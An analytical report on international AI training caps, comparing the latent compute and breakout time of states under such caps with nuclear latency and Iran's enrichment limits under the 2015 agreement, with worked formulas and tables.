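# Chip stockpiles, fabrication capacity and breakout potential under AI training caps

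## What a training cap limits and what it leaves in place

A training cap is an agreed limit on the computation that may be used to train one AI model. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have proposed that states, above all the United States and China, adopt such a cap by treaty to stop the development of AI systems too powerful to control. They chose computation because officials can measure it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that regulators can also restrict it before a dangerous model exists, while tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody has anticipated.

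A training cap restricts how a state uses its computing hardware but need not limit the hardware itself. A state can keep its AI chips, the factories that make them and the data centers that house them, and resume large-scale training if it leaves the agreement. Whether a state would be wise to sign depends partly on how quickly it could resume training and whether its rival could do so as quickly.

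### Three uses of the same chips

Developers use AI chips for training, inference and research experiments. Training means running a large body of data through a model and adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do other work for users. Research experiments are smaller training and test runs that developers use to find out which methods are worth using in a large run.

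The same chip can serve all three purposes, but training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Slow cables could therefore limit a cluster to inference. This barrier may not last, since Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which models trained with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed reached comparable performance.

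A training cap mainly limits the use of chips for training. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets companies keep running existing models so that the public still benefits from them. Experiments count as training under its definition, which covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and large searches over settings. But the cap applies to each run separately, and runs below 10²² operations need neither a report nor approval. Separate prohibitions in the draft cover research into better methods.

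### The units

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the number of arithmetic steps in a computation. FLOP/s, sometimes confusingly written FLOPS, is the rate at which hardware performs them. The size of a training run in FLOP equals the cluster's rate multiplied by the run's duration, so a large cluster can finish in hours a run that would take a small one years.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues put it at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion ignores memory and networking, which also affect how well a chip trains models, but Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider arithmetic speed more important.

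In their draft's example, 16 H100s doing 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The largest data centers hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scaled up to 100,000 H100s, the same calculation gives 2.8 hours for 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3,100 runs of that size in a year.

### Four kinds of limit

An agreement could limit the size of a single training run, the speed of a cluster, the number of chips a state holds or the number it produces. How much capacity remains depends on which of these it limits.

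Strictly speaking, a training cap limits the FLOP used in a single training run. A state can still own any number of chips and carry out any number of smaller runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could evade the cap by splitting a large run into many pieces that each stay under it.

A cap on cluster speed, stated in FLOP/s, limits how many chips may work together but not how many separate clusters may exist. An operator who wants to exceed the limit on a training run must then train for longer or first connect several clusters.

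The other two limits apply to hardware. A ceiling on chips held, measured in H100-equivalents, would reduce the stock available for a prohibited run. A ceiling on production, measured in H100-equivalents per year, would slow the growth of that stock but would not remove chips already delivered.

Published proposals focus on training runs and clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four specify thresholds. Two of the four were introduced earlier. The others are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Miotti's earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a cap on its own. The figures for *A Narrow Path* below come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

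| Proposal | Size of one run | Speed of a cluster | Chips held | Chips produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | Limits on networking; 10²⁰ FLOP/s as an example | Quotas on purchases, no figure | Quotas, no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | No ceiling | Optional yearly limit, no figure |
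| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | None listed | None listed |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, on the running of models | None listed | None listed |

The entries differ more than the columns show. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10²⁵ FLOP from regulatory proposals as an initial ceiling above which closer scrutiny begins. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as a strict limit, with anything above it prohibited. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so a strict limit may have been intended in the earlier one too, but the text does not state this.

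Aguirre would apply a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP to all the computation behind a model's output, which the definitions attached to *Keep the Future Human* say includes data preparation, training, fine-tuning and inference. His second limit, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, restricts how fast a deployed model may run. It does not directly cap the size of a cluster, but he separately describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which could do so.

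The draft by Scher and colleagues requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and inspected facility, but it sets no maximum size for clusters there. *A Narrow Path* is stricter, limiting clusters to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s at peak 16-bit speed. A cluster at that limit, running without pause, would need a little over three years to reach the plan's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run (both figures are simple arithmetic), so the speed limit would usually constrain developers before the run limit did.

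The proposed limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers had already exceeded the lowest by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 used 3×10²⁴ FLOP and count between 50 and 100 existing models above their cap. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP was higher than any training run he knew of in March 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low figure by arguing that nobody knows how much computation produces dangerous abilities.

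A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or by a factor of 27 over three years. Partly for this reason, their draft and Aguirre's essay both make the limits adjustable. But lowering the cap widens the gap between the training a state is allowed to do and the training its hardware could do, unless the agreement also reduces the hardware.

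### The diplomatic position

No international training cap is in force as of early October 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets a FLOP threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, but these thresholds trigger duties such as reporting rather than prohibiting training runs.

China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit training. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and they proposed building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. A dialogue would fit the first stage, but it might not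 lead to a cap.

### Latent compute

A training cap leaves in place installed chips, stored chips and parts, factory output and data-center capacity that could be used for a prohibited training run. This capacity can be called latent compute, after nuclear latency, which describes a state that has no nuclear weapons but has the materials, plants and skills to build them.

Installed chips are the most ready for use because they already have power, cooling and a network. Stored chips need somewhere to run, and stored parts, such as high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip), also need assembly. Factories add new chips each month, but data-center capacity, meaning buildings with electricity and cooling, limits how many chips a state can operate at once. Scher and colleagues treat a state's stock (what it has now) differently from its flow (what it can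 add in a month or a year). They presume approval for sales of chips between parties but not for sales of chip-making equipment, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory may produce chips for many.

None of the four proposals would eliminate latent compute, and none is presented as doing so. Aguirre expects that even capped models will need "huge amounts of specialized components" for training and inference. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips but decided against it, because they think monitoring is feasible and want people to keep using current AI. Their draft allows for a yearly limit on chip production, with the stated aim of preventing stockpiles that would shorten a state's path to superintelligence after it withdraws. The limit is optional, however, and the draft's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, would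 have to agree on it by consensus. The state with more to lose from the limit could therefore block it.

A count of a state's working chips can overstate or understate its latent compute, meaning the compute it could bring to a prohibited training run. Some chips could contribute little to a large run, for instance because they sit in small groups on slow networks or because the state cannot spare them from other work. The count also omits resources not yet in use for computing, such as memory in a warehouse, a factory's next year of output and an empty hall with a power connection.

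A hidden program is a separate problem because it uses chips that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten treat detecting hidden capacity as a different task from keeping monitored facilities within the rules. Latent compute, by contrast, can be lawful, declared and under inspection. Inspectors may know where every chip is and still be unable to stop a government that expels them and starts a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on sanctions and, if necessary, more forceful disruption. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze responses to violations. Better detection would therefore help against a secret project but do much less about an open decision to leave the agreement, beyond giving the other side earlier notice.

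### Relative gains

Two states can both benefit from a cap, but unequally. A state's relative gains are what it gains from an agreement compared with what its rival gains.

Suppose states A and B both accept a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run. A holds one million H100-equivalents and B holds 100,000. Each worries that the other will abandon the cap and carry out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If each could use all its chips at once, at the speeds in the sixteen-H100 example, A would finish in about 12 days and B in about 117. Suppose also that without the agreement, each state would have to assume that its rival's run might already be complete. The agreement then gives A about 117 days of safety from B, and B about 12 days of safety from A. Both are better off, but B gains about 105 days less than A.

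The numbers are invented and leave out the time either state would need to prepare. They show only that the same limit on training can improve one state's security more than the other's. Whether B should refuse the agreement depends on what A could do with its lead and how soon B could detect A's training run and respond.

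## Nuclear latency and breakout time

Arms control officials have had to estimate how long a state would need to build a nuclear weapon and whether others could act before it finished. Their methods are the closest precedent for measuring latent compute, although a chip, unlike the uranium in a bomb, can be reused for many training runs.

### Latency, hedging and breakout

Researchers often test for nuclear latency by asking only whether a state can enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and reprocessing extracts plutonium. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of how latency affects American cooperation with other states, finds that 31 states have been latent by this test at some time, compared with 13 that have ever had nuclear weapons.

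Latency does not show what a state intends, because the plants that could make material for a weapon also make fuel for power stations. A state that only wants fuel may own the same plants as one engaged in nuclear hedging, a deliberate policy of keeping the option of a weapon open. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that some countries are considering their own enrichment because Russia holds more than 40% of world capacity and supplies could fail.

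Breakout begins when a state decides to abandon the limits on its nuclear program and make weapons material as fast as it can, usually at plants that inspectors already know about. In a covert breakout, the state uses undeclared sites instead and may work more slowly to avoid detection.

Japan and Iran can both enrich uranium, but other governments treat them very differently. Japan built enrichment and reprocessing plants for its power industry and owns tonnes of separated plutonium. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) lists it with Germany and Brazil among the countries that could build nuclear weapons but choose not to. Iran also says its program is peaceful, but US officials believe it ran a weapons program until late 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Japan's plants cause little alarm abroad, while Iran's have led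 to years of sanctions and, since June 2025, two bombing campaigns.

### How to calculate breakout time

Breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Every country has a breakout time, as the Arms Control Association points out in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). For a state that enriches uranium, it depends on the size and enrichment level of its uranium stock, the number of centrifuges and the output of each. Centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) to separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238.

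Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3–5%, and weapons designers usually want more than 90%, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

Analysts generally estimate the material needed for one bomb using the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The Arms Control Association gives this quantity as 25 kg of HEU. Experienced weapons states have managed with less, but a state building its first bomb might need more because it would waste some material. The Romanian broadcaster B1TV reported in *Raport secret* that the agency treats about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% as enough for a bomb after further enrichment. That amount contains about 25 kg of uranium-235, so the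 calculations below assume that much per bomb.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and leaves W kilograms of depleted waste. The work required is:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The breakout time in years is the work still to be done divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a year, not counting the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

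The formula also explains why uranium enriched to 60% is so close to weapons grade. The table gives the share of the total work of enriching natural uranium to 90% that a state has completed at each level. The figures are calculated and assume that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | Work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 0% |
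| 3.67% | 26 | 64% |
| 20% | 4 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100% |

Most of the effort of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes in the early stages, when centrifuges have to process a lot of uranium-238 to gain a little uranium-235. By 60% enrichment, most of the uranium-238 is gone and little gas remains to be processed. The Arms Control Association estimates that about nine-tenths of the effort is complete at 20% enrichment.

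Producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU) starting from natural uranium, but only about 126 SWU starting from uranium already enriched to 60%. A plant with 5,060 of Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, each doing 0.9 SWU a year, would need about 14 months starting from natural uranium and ten days starting from 60%.

Published estimates of breakout time vary because analysts make different assumptions. Years of IAEA reports have established the output of the IR-1 fairly well, but Iran's advanced centrifuges have a much shorter public record. Analysts must also guess how fast Iran could rearrange its machines, how many would break and how many more it could install during the attempt.

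### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The technical terms in *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), restricted both how much uranium Iran could hold and how fast it could enrich more.

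Iran agreed to use no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges to enrich uranium for ten years, and to enrich it to no more than 3.67% for 15 years. All enrichment had to take place at Natanz. The underground plant at Fordow could keep 1,044 centrifuges but could not enrich uranium. That left 6,104 installed centrifuges, about a third of the previous number, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). The stock of low-enriched uranium had to fall from 10,000 kg to 300 kg, measured as UF6, and stay there for 15 years.

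Iran was allowed to keep its surplus centrifuges. It moved them to a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring and could use the stored IR-1s to replace broken ones. The research terms allowed Iran to test small numbers of more advanced models as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium from them. Iran also agreed not to produce or work uranium metal for 15 years, so the limits covered making a weapon's core as well as making the material for it.

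Before the limits took effect, US officials thought Iran would need two to three months to make enough material for one bomb. With the limits in place, they estimated about a year. A rough calculation gives similar results. It again assumes 0.9 SWU per centrifuge and 0.3% waste, and that the old stock was enriched to 3.67%. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing gives the uranium content of 300 kg of UF6 as 202.8 kg.

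| | Before the limits | Under the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Work they can do in a year | 9,000 SWU | 4,554 SWU |
| Low-enriched uranium available | More than one bomb requires | 203 kg |
| Work still needed for one bomb | 1,920 SWU | 4,420 SWU |
| Time | 2.6 months | 11.6 months |

The close match is partly luck, since the calculation leaves out breakages and the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges. If each centrifuge produced 0.7 SWU instead of 0.9, the calculated breakout time under the limits would rise to 15 months.

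By the same calculation, halving the number of centrifuges without cutting the uranium stock would have given a breakout time of about five months, and cutting the stock while keeping all the centrifuges would have given about six. Negotiators needed both limits to get near a year, because most of the enrichment work is already done when a country starts with a large stock of partly enriched uranium.

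### Detection and response

Jon Wolfsthal, an official on President Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the year was meant to leave enough time for an international response, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreement itself did not stipulate a breakout time.

No one can respond to a violation until it is detected. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary describes inspections as a way to verify states' commitments and to deter violations through the risk of early detection, but the agency concedes that it cannot provide absolute assurance. How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's reasoning that inspectors should assume the state has already built the conversion facilities,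 tested the process and finished the weapon's non-nuclear parts. Detection should then take about as long as conversion. The resulting goals range from about a month for highly enriched uranium (HEU) to about a year for low-enriched uranium.

The agency may allow itself more time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. For a state with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, even the one-month goal may be too slow. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in May 2025 that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily at the time, so they might have noticed such a move well within a month, but governments would still have had only days to decide what to do.

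### Objections to the one-year figure

Critics complained that a year was too short, and some analysts doubted that breakout time was the right measure. One reason is that it covers only the time needed to produce enough nuclear material for a weapon. After enrichment, Iran would still have to convert the gas to metal, shape the metal into a core, combine it with explosives and other components, and fit the device to a missile. When the talks ended, US intelligence agencies thought these steps would take about a year but could proceed alongside enrichment, so the total would still be about a year.

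Other estimates have differed widely. Leaked reports of an Israeli assessment in 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but he did not explain his assumptions. A single untested bomb would also have limited military value, and a state that wanted several would need more material and time.

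The figure also rested on the assumption that Iran would use its declared centrifuge plants, so it did not measure how long a hidden plant would take. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* argues that Iran probably would not use the declared plants, because the IAEA would almost certainly notice. The agreement could therefore lengthen breakout time at declared plants without lengthening it at secret ones. IAEA and US officials said they could also detect a secret attempt, and neither has publicly described evidence that Iran is secretly producing fissile material.

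The limits on Iran's enrichment capacity were due to start lapsing in January 2026, after which its breakout time would have fallen even if every party had complied. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that from the eighth year of the deal Iran could build and store advanced centrifuges for later installation, giving it a "surge capacity" when the early limits ended.

Restoring the limits cannot reverse some gains in capability. After Iran had spent several years running more advanced centrifuges, State Department officials said that a return to the agreement would leave it with a breakout time of less than a year. Iran could give up the centrifuges and the uranium but would keep the experience it had gained from running the machines.

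Supporters of the measure made more modest claims for it. One State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it helped quantify what the United States wanted from the talks and sell the result politically. Breakout time is weak evidence of intentions, however. Between 2019 and mid-2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months, but US officials saw no decision by Iran to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association worried that officials might treat a short breakout time as the last chance to act and use it to justify a military strike, which could persuade Iran to seek a weapon.

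### Iran's position in 2026

The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, before its limits expired, and Iran began exceeding them the following year. By March 2022 the State Department thought that Iran might need as little as a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. Before the 2025 attack, US intelligence agencies believed Iran could make the material and build a bomb in three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. After that attack, they raised the estimate to nine months to a year, and it was unchanged after two months of the 2026 war. These estimates are much longer than the one week for material because they also include building the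 bomb.

The June attack destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran may still have its enriched uranium. Before the bombing it held 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. A state with this stock no longer needs a large plant. By simple arithmetic, 500 IR-1 centrifuges in a hidden hall, each producing 0.9 SWU a year, could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in a little over three months.

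Nobody outside Iran can now check the figures that go into such a calculation. The IAEA said in a report of November 13, 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg at lower enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its material in peaceful use, though that is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. US officials and Iran's ambassador to the agency said in the spring that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

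No inspector has seen the new enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran disclosed to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. The bombing began the next day, before the planned visit. The agency still does not know the facility's exact location or condition, as Weiss (2026) reported in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*.

In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom have since demanded that inspections resume. Iran, Russia and China reply that this requires both an end to attacks and guarantees against new ones (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). The bombing added several months to the estimated time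 Iran would need to build a weapon, but it also ended inspections at Iran's enrichment sites.

### Does latency make a state safer?

A state that could build a bomb quickly might deter attack without building one, or it might frighten a rival into attacking first. Researchers have tried to settle the question with historical data, much of it from *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), a record of which countries had latent capability between 1939 and 2012. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 plants and records when each operated, whether it had a military purpose, whether foreigners helped and whether the state may have built it in secret.

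In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark examined whether enrichment and reprocessing plants act as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip, or merely attract sanctions and preventive strikes. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected Iran's capability under the 2015 agreement to do the country more harm than good. Early statistical work also suggested that states with nuclear latency start more international conflicts, though the evidence is not conclusive.

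A state's bargaining power may depend on how much nuclear latency it has. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied historical cases in which states threatened to build a bomb to win concessions from Washington. He found a "sweet spot" between too little capability and too much. A state far from a bomb cannot make the threat convincingly, while a state on the verge of building one has trouble convincing others that it will stop in return for a concession.

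Fuhrmann reaches a more favorable conclusion about deterrence in his later book. Using new statistical evidence and case studies, he finds that latency can deter rivals and increase a state's influence, but can also set off conflict and arms races. The opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways an unarmed state might deter a rival: threatening to build weapons if provoked, warning that an attack today could bring nuclear retaliation once it has built them, and leaving the rival unsure how close the state already is to having a weapon. He considers each difficult to use successfully.

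Whether states benefit from nuclear latency appears to depend largely on restraint. According to *Influence Without Arms* (2025), the research firm NSI's summary of a talk by Fuhrmann, latent states with restrained programs tend to benefit, while states that actively pursue weapons face entrenched opposition and the risk of preventive strikes. This could partly reconcile his findings with those of Mehta and Whitlark, since an average over all latent states would combine countries like Japan with countries like Iran.

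These studies do not prove that latency caused the outcomes. States with dangerous neighbors have more reason to acquire enrichment plants and are also more likely to face attack, so plants and attacks could be correlated even if the plants made no difference. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) wrote that very little is known about latency. Even a detailed record of which states had plants does not show how quickly each could have produced a bomb. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether latency matters than on how much a state gains or loses when its breakout time falls from a year to a month.

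## How to calculate breakout time under a training cap

Breakout time under a training cap is the time between when a state decides to abandon the cap and when it finishes the training run it wants. The calculation resembles the one for Iran's uranium, with FLOP in place of enrichment work and chips in place of centrifuges. It also includes the time a state needs to prepare, which the uranium calculation left out.

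### The basic formula

The simplest version has four inputs:

- C is the computation the run needs, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips the state can use, in H100-equivalents.
- r is the useful work one chip does in a day, in FLOP.
- p is the preparation time in days, for assembling staff, data, code and a working cluster.

Together the chips perform N × r FLOP a day, so the breakout time T in days is:

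T = p + C / (N × r)

More chips shorten the second term but leave p unchanged.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. During training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the examples below assume that they work at 35% of that speed. Each chip then performs r = 3×10¹⁹ FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds. This figure is cautious. MIRI's sixteen-H100 example implies nearly three times as much work per chip, because it uses faster 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Tripling r would cut every computing time below to a third.

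### A worked example

In this example, two fictional states each need an assumed 90 days to prepare. State A has 10 million H100-equivalents, which can perform 3×10²⁶ FLOP a day, and State B has 2 million, which can perform 6×10²⁵. The smallest run in the table, 10²⁷ FLOP, matches the highest limit in the published proposals.

| Computation needed | Computing time, State A | Computing time, State B | Breakout time, State A | Breakout time, State B |
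|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 days | 17 days | 93 days | 107 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 33 days | 167 days | 123 days | 257 days |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 333 days | 1,667 days | 423 days | 1,757 days |

At 10²⁷ FLOP, State A finishes only 13 days before State B despite its fivefold advantage in chips, because both spend most of the time preparing. If State B could prepare in 70 days, it would finish first. At 10²⁹ FLOP, State B takes more than four times as long as State A, and a few weeks more or less of preparation makes little difference.

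Preparation time therefore matters a lot for smaller runs, and it probably depends on what the cap allows. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan both regulate training runs from 10²⁵ FLOP but prohibit them only above 10²⁷, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Developers allowed to train in that range would keep experienced teams and tested code, so they could prepare faster than developers under a cap of 10²⁴. But if clusters were limited to about 10,000 H100s, as in *A Narrow Path*, State A would start with a thousand separate clusters and have to connect many of them before it could train at the speed in the table.

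### Adding new chips

A long run also gives factories time to deliver more chips. If a state adds g chips a day, it has g × t new chips after t days, but on average each has worked for only half that time. The total computation after t days is:

C = r × (N × t + g × t² / 2)

Breakout time is then T = p + t. Solving for t gives:

t = (√(N² + 2 × g × C / r) − N) / g

Suppose State A adds 10 million chips a year, or about 27,400 a day, and State B adds 400,000 a year, or about 1,100 a day. For a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, these additions cut State A's computing time from 333 days to 249, and State B's from 1,667 to 1,243. In 249 days, State A's original chips supply 2.49 billion chip-days and its new chips supply about 0.85 billion. At 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per chip-day, the total of 3.34 billion chip-days gives 10²⁹ FLOP.

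The new chips shorten a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by less than two hours for State B and less than half an hour for State A, so production capacity affects breakout time only when the run is long.

These figures include only deliveries made after training begins. If the factories also deliver chips during the 90 days of preparation, the computing times for 10²⁹ FLOP fall to 216 days for State A and 1,208 for State B. The formula also assumes that the state can add new chips to a run already under way and has power and buildings for them.

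### Why the real time would probably be longer

For a given run, the formula gives a lower bound on breakout time when N includes every chip in the country. For example, it gives 48 minutes for State A to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, but a real training run would take longer. A model learns through a long series of updates, each of which depends on the one before. The chips have to exchange results after each update, so beyond some point, extra chips spend more time waiting than computing.

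Developers may get better at using many chips at once. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch suggests that developers could use more chips or spread training over more clusters if runs stop getting longer. However, a state might still be unable to connect all its sites well enough to use them in a single run.

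Many chips would also be needed for other work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that, at full speed, uses half of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If State A could spare only half of its chips, its 333 days would become 667. If it could use only a fifth of them while State B used all of its own, the two would need the same computing time. A government could order companies to stop serving customers, but that would harm businesses and public services that rely on AI.

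### What counts as breakout

The IAEA's significant quantity gives analysts of nuclear breakout a fixed target. A training cap has no equivalent, so the estimated breakout time depends heavily on which target analysts choose. If breakout means exceeding a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP by any amount, both states could do it within hours of finishing their preparations. If it means training a model that gives one state a decisive military advantage, nobody knows the value of C.

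MIRI explains why C is so hard to estimate. "Scaling laws" relate training computation to a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error does not translate directly into a particular ability, such as doing AI research without help. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, while both are improving quickly. Analysts can therefore calculate the time to reach a given number of FLOP much more reliably than the time to reach a dangerous ability.

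An analyst can avoid choosing a target by fixing the time and calculating how large a run a state could complete. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean how far developers could quickly raise their models' abilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computation. It suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In 90 days of computing, State A could complete a run of 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP and State B a run of 5.4×10²⁷ FLOP. Relative to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, State A's overhang is about 3.4 orders of magnitude and State B's is about 2.7. This measures how much computation each state could add, but not whether the extra computation would produce anything dangerous.

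An analyst who wants to know when a rival is in danger should also add to T the time between the end of the training run and the model's use against that rival. In that time the state has to test the model and then needs chips to run it, perhaps in many copies.

### Better algorithms and the cost of experiments

Better algorithms reduce C. If C falls by a factor of three each year, which MIRI thinks is slower than recent progress, a model that needs 10²⁹ FLOP today would need about 3.7×10²⁷ after three years. State A's computing time would fall from 333 days to 12 and State B's from 1,667 to 62, even if neither added a chip. Preparation would again be most of the breakout time, so State A's advantage in chips would matter less.

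Algorithmic progress might slow under a cap. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model it as a result of investment in computing. In their model, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete grows in proportion to computing power, so slower growth in computing power would also slow the systems' improvement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations researchers could still have discovered under compute limits of different sizes, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

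The two papers disagree less about a training cap than they may seem to. A cap on single runs does not limit the number of smaller experiments, so total computing power could keep growing, and algorithms could keep improving even if Whitfill and colleagues are right. MIRI's draft has separate limits on research. To enforce them, inspectors would probably check runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP against a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement, and treat any newer ones as a sign of illegal research.

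Falling requirements also make it unwise to begin a very long run immediately. Suppose that C falls threefold each year and that a run must use the methods available when it starts. State B would need 1,667 days to finish a run of 10²⁹ FLOP begun immediately. If it waited 536 days for better methods, the run would take only 332 days and finish on day 868. State A would gain nothing by waiting, so State B would finish about 535 days after it, compared with 1,333 days if both started immediately. At this rate of progress, roughly a year and a half of algorithmic improvement offsets a fivefold advantage in chips.

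Experiments lengthen breakout time because they add to C. A state that has never trained a model above the cap has no tested recipe for doing so, and mistakes in a long run waste a lot of computation, so it has reason to experiment first. If its experiments use as much computation as the final run, its computing time doubles.

Research also benefits less from extra chips than the formula assumes, since researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. In Gan's model, quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress. By the same rule, State A's fivefold advantage would make its research about 2.2 times as fast as State B's. Work that took State A 333 days would take State B about 745, instead of the 1,667 in the table. Gan assumed this relationship rather than estimating it from data, but some reduction in the advantage seems likely whenever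 a breakout involves real research and not just a larger version of a familiar run.

### Breakout time while both sides comply

If States A and B obeyed the cap for two years while adding chips at the rates above, which the cap allows, State A's computing time for 10²⁹ FLOP would fall from 249 days to 106. State B's would fall only from 1,243 days to 996.

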